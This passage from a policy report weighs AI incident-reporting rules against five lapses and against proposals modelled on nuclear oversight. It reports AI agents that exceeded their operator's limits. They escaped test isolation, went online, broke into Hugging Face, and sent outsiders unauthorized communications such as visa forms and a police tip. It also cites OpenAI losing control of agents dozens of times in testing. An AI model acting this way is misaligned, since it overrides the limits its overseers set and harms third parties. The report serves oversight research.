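Congress has not created a reporting duty for AI developers, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have described what a good one might cover. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for what most other sources call advanced AI.

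The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. The actions need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies note that near misses can reveal weak safeguards.

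These definitions fit the 2026 cases well. The breach of Hugging Face was a control incident. The unauthorized internet access in late May was at least a near miss and probably a separate control incident, since agents had gone beyond limits OpenAI had set. Anthropic's visa forms and police tip also fit, because the guidance gives unauthorized communication with outsiders as an example.

But the definitions leave out lapses that people cause. The guidance treats an action as instructed if an operator or an attacker directed it, so Grok's replies after the May edit would not meet the definitions. The leak of Llama's weights, the intrusion into OpenAI's forum and Microsoft's exposed link would not meet them either. Older cybersecurity guidance covers many such events, and the agencies say their new practices build on it.

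Some of the practices address mistakes described in earlier sections. One is to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which might have saved GitGuardian several hours of looking for someone at xAI to warn. Another is to verify that containment works before letting agents resume, which might have caught the gap that OpenAI's July repairs left.

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, confirms that all the practices in the guidance are voluntary. The guidance could still bind some companies in California, because SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. The state would first have to adopt a regulation designating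 the document. A company that then chose this route would violate state law if it failed to follow the guidance.

It is not yet clear which federal body would lead on such reports. The White House has its own AI task force. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) described it in October as short of expertise and partners, and reported that CISA, one of the three agencies behind the guidance, had no visible role in the task force.

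## What the cases show together

In all five cases, at least one safeguard failed completely. The cases differ in what protection was left and how the public found out.

| Case | Safeguard | Degree of failure | Remaining protection | Outcome under the nuclear criteria | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama leak, 2023 | Approval and a licence before download | Complete | None once the files were out | Call within eight hours; written report | A post on 4chan |
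| OpenAI forum breach, 2023 | Controls on who could enter the forum | Complete for this intruder | Separation from the systems that held the models | Probably a call within eight hours, perhaps retracted later | A newspaper article with anonymous sources |
| Microsoft's storage link, 2023 | Limits on access to a storage account | Complete for anyone with the link | None known for the published models | Call within eight hours; written report | Announcements by Wiz and Microsoft |
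| Edit to Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Review of prompt changes | Complete for this edit | The model's training and any filters | Call within four hours; written report | Grok's strange replies |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Isolation of tests from the internet | Complete, more than once | None at OpenAI | Call within eight hours, perhaps one; written report | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's |

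These outcomes are all hypothetical. xAI's two other lapses in 2025 would have required less reporting under the nuclear rules. The February edit would have needed an internal record, and the faulty July update would have needed a written report.

In all five cases, someone outside the company knew about the lapse before the company told the public, or at the same time. These outsiders were a forum user, a newspaper's sources, a security firm, a chatbot's users and the victim of an attack.

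### How long each lapse stayed hidden

A reporting rule can do little about the time between the start of a lapse and the company's discovery of it. Once the company knew, though, a report could have informed the public sooner, or at least a regulator.

| Case | From the start to the company's knowledge | From the company's knowledge to the public's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama leak | 0 to 4 days | None; the files were public from the start |
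| OpenAI forum breach | Unknown, but under four months | At least 14 months |
| Microsoft's storage link | 1,067 days, or fewer if the scanner's dismissed finding counts | 88 days, or more if it counts |
| Edit to Grok's prompt | Probably hours | None for the replies; about a day for xAI's explanation |
| Hugging Face breach | A few days if the team that saw agents online in May counts; otherwise 54 days | 51 to 56 days if that team counts; otherwise 2 days |

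Reports would presumably add most where a lapse is invisible from outside, and least where it is public within hours. The forum breach fits this well. Even if the intruder got in on 1 January 2023 and OpenAI noticed only at the end of April, OpenAI knew about the breach for more than three quarters of the time between the intrusion and the newspaper article.

The public was equally unaware of Microsoft's link, but a duty to report would have helped much less, because a report is only useful if the company knows something that others don't. About 92 per cent of the time between the link's publication and the announcement had passed before Wiz warned Microsoft. A prompt report would have saved 88 days, whereas better handling of the scanner's finding might have saved years.

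The Grok case contradicts the other half of the claim, about written reports. Anyone on X could see the replies within hours, yet almost 19 months later xAI has not said who made the edit or how that person got round the review. Llama is similar, since Meta never said whose download link had leaked. The claim is right that a telephone call would have told a regulator almost nothing new in either case, but a written report would have had to explain the cause.

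The damage from a lapse can also be visible while its origin stays hidden. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) dates the attack to 11 July 2026, five days before Hugging Face announced it. It took another five days for the public to learn whose agents were responsible. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) argues that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, going back to late May. If its team's observations count as the company's knowledge, OpenAI had the most useful information for more than seven weeks.

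### Narrow and broad readings of "barrier"

The outcomes depend partly on what counts as a barrier. A narrow reading includes only controls that prevent mass harm or keep model weights from people who should not have them. A broad reading includes any control the developer publicly relies on. In the table, the same reading applies to the "protected systems" in the rule on cyber attacks.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
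|---|---|---|
| Llama leak | Call within eight hours | Call within eight hours |
| OpenAI forum breach | Probably a call within eight hours | Probably a call within eight hours |
| Microsoft's storage link | Internal record | Call within eight hours |
| Edit to Grok's prompt | Internal record | Call within four hours |
| Hugging Face breach | Call in July | Call by about 1 June |

Microsoft's case would not require a call under the narrow reading, because its image-recognition models were free for anyone to download and could hardly cause mass harm. It would require one if protecting weights also meant keeping strangers from altering them.

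The classification of the Grok edit is less certain than the table suggests, even under the broad reading. xAI publicly mentioned its review process only after someone had evaded it, and written evidence that xAI relied on the prompt appeared even later. Anyone who interprets "publicly relies on" strictly would ask for an internal record under both readings.

The forum breach has the same outcome under both readings because both protect the systems that held the models. The duty to call would have come from a possible later attack on those systems, not from the forum itself. The verdict is weak because only OpenAI knows what the posts contained.

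The Llama leak and the Hugging Face breach have firmer cases for a call under both readings, though the date changes for Hugging Face. The narrow reading clearly covers isolation during a test of hacking ability, but it might not cover isolation during ordinary training, which is where the May signs appeared. The Llama leak qualifies because the narrow reading covers anything that protects weights, however harmless the model. If the weights must also be dangerous, the Llama leak is also excluded, and the Hugging Face breach is the only one of the five with a firm case for a call under every version.

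### Tests designed for AI

The NRC wrote its criteria for reactors. Researchers have since proposed tests for AI that do not need a counterpart to fuel cladding.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers be required to write a "national security case" before releasing a leading model. The case is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Most of the AI companies in the five lapses had no document showing what they relied on, and the case would provide one.

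Ortega prefers this test to the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which asks whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff who learn that someone will use their model in an attack on a water plant may have no water expert to judge whether serious harm is plausible. They can more easily compare the event with a written claim, because the developer has done much of the thinking beforehand.

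The Hugging Face breach is easy to judge by this test, because agents breaking into another company by themselves would weaken almost any claim that OpenAI's models posed no unacceptable cyber threat. It is harder to tell whether the proposal would apply, since it covers only publicly deployed systems. Arnold and Llerena identify two models behind the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use too.

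Grok's May edit is hard to judge. If xAI had claimed that nobody could remove the chatbot's safety instructions without review, the edit would have disproved the claim. But an edit about South Africa would not have weakened any claim if xAI had relied only on the model's training. Ortega acknowledges that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible. He suggests that an agency could check that each safety case contains basic claims, such as the absence of unacceptable cyber risk. That would not settle how to treat the Grok edit, since it has no obvious bearing on cyber risk. He also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, which is much the same problem as deciding what "seriously degraded" means.

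*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead arranges events by how close they come to harm. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. It becomes a situation once the system is exposed to the outside world. A near miss is the next step, and a harm event is the last. The paper calls hazards and situations "issues" and reserves "incidents" for near misses and harm events.

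The Hugging Face breach is again easy to classify on this scale. The gap in OpenAI's isolation was a hazard. It became at least a situation when agents went online in late May, and the break-in was a harm event. Microsoft's link is harder to classify because it was public for three years and nothing is known to have happened. That makes it a situation, which counts as an issue, not an incident. Wei and Heim also mostly leave aside security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system.

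The nuclear rules would still have required a call about Microsoft's link, because they start earlier on the scale. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems in nuclear power and civil aviation appear to accept issues as well as incidents. They suggest that AI issues may need a separate channel, because only outside experts may be able to find some flaws. Wiz's discovery of the link is a good example.

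*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI on 18 September 2026, deals more with the whole reporting system than with the definition of an incident. It proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious events. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to their owners, and plan repairs, which someone would then check.

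GovAI's proposals closely fit its main example, the Hugging Face breach. The breach began in internal tests, Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it, and the outside researchers had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards.

The forum breach is a harder case for GovAI's proposals. An independent investigator could have checked whether the intruder really stayed away from the models, which is the main thing outsiders still want to know. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the breach as a serious near miss, and its executives thought it was minor. The brief is also mainly about misbehaving AI systems, and the intruder was a person.

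GovAI also proposes trialling safe harbour arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Such protection might have made OpenAI more willing to call. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court cases.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

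A lapse is easier to call serious once its outcome is known, so a fair check uses only what each company knew on the day. Meta could see that its files were on a public forum, Wiz had told Microsoft about the link, and xAI knew that someone had got round its review, so none of those verdicts depends on later events. OpenAI's forum breach looks less serious in hindsight, because the company had more reason to report it when it first found an intruder than after it had investigated.

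The objection about hindsight is stronger for the earliest date in the Hugging Face case. In May 2026, agents with an unexpected internet connection looked like an ordinary bug. The verdict that OpenAI should have called by about 1 June rests on a limit the company had set for itself, but it is hard to judge that limit without thinking of what happened in July. The objection applies much less to the case for a call on 5 July, after the outage.

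Another objection is that these are famous cases, all of which eventually became public. The sample cannot include lapses that nobody outside has noticed, and there is good evidence that such lapses exist. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI had also introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

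The intervals in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because some lapses are still hidden. The cases are also well known, which skews the sample towards serious lapses. All five would probably have required a call, but they can't be used to estimate how many lapses in general would. The less famous leaks suggest that the share is lower, since an internal record would have been enough for either of xAI's exposed keys.

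### How many reports would there be?

U.S. nuclear plants file so few reports that a handful of analysts can read them all. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 licensee event reports in 2024, fewer than two for each of the country's 94 operating reactors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024) counts 138 in 2023.

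AI developers might produce far more reports, especially if they had to report near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harm events. According to California, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, which gives some idea of the scale for one company. Eighty reports would be about half of what the NRC receives in a year, which is a lot for one company but manageable.

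The reporting threshold matters more than the number of companies. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous duties can overwhelm a system with poor reports. They would start by requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and keep reporting of lesser harms voluntary. A similar proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports of near misses voluntary.

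That would keep the numbers down, but it would probably make reports about OpenAI's forum and Microsoft's link voluntary too. OpenAI was already free to report its breach in 2023 and chose not to. Voluntary systems also have a mixed record. Wei and Heim report that NASA's confidential aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, while a similar system for American railways attracted only 23 of 800 companies. They think AI developers may also be hard to recruit, partly because the developers compete so closely.

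### Would a regulator have acted?

The best evidence that nuclear reports are useful comes from the NRC's accident precursor programme, through which the agency looks for events that could have led to reactor core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to an expert committee that in 1978 urged the agency to learn more from operating experience. The agency set it up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

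A contractor first checks each licensee event report against a list of warning signs. Analysts then study the remaining events, using a mathematical model of the plant if necessary. They calculate how much a degraded condition raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An increase of at least one in a million makes the condition a precursor, and an increase of at least one in a thousand makes it a significant precursor. Scoring events this way also reduces hindsight bias, because the score depends on what could have happened.

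The first check removed 141 of the 165 reports in 2024, or 85 per cent. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. They added a tenth, at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, which had no event report. From 2015 to 2024 they found 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. Two of these accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, which is a reason to collect many reports to find the few that matter.

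Significant precursors have become much rarer. The NRC lists 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one between 2000 and mid-2024. That one was at Davis-Besse in 2002, where the corroded vessel head and other faults raised the probability of core damage by about six in a thousand. Reporting cannot be credited with the whole decline, because the NRC and the industry changed much else after Three Mile Island, but the figures are consistent with plants having learned from one another's failures.

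The same list shows the risk of relying on reports alone. It includes the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977, the near miss whose lesson never reached Three Mile Island. Analysts put the probability of core damage at one in a thousand, just enough to count as significant. None of the other seven events listed from 1977 scored lower, so even if the programme had existed then, the most important warning of the year might not have stood out.

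The NRC acts on what it learns from inspections as well as from reports. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024, including the one at Waterford, came from inspection findings. For 2024, the NRC (2025) put nine reactors in its second performance category, which brings extra inspections, and several of them were at plants with precursors that year. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* gives the number for 2025 as five and says Waterford had resolved its issues.

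A duty to report can also change behaviour before a regulator acts. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that made companies report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because the duty deterred unsafe practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

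An AI regulator would have had far fewer resources than the NRC. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main technical body for AI at the time, had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Amazon's investment in Anthropic was 400 times as large. The institute was only just being created in 2023, when people inside the companies learned of three of the five lapses. A report about OpenAI's forum would probably have reached officials who lacked the expertise to question it.

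By 2026 the government was more likely to respond, but it was still improvising. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's framework for the most powerful models had no process for public incident reporting. In October Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and other unintended actions. Hoefer writes that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and within days it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. An event that had harmed nobody had helped to prompt action, but no working system was in place yet. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.
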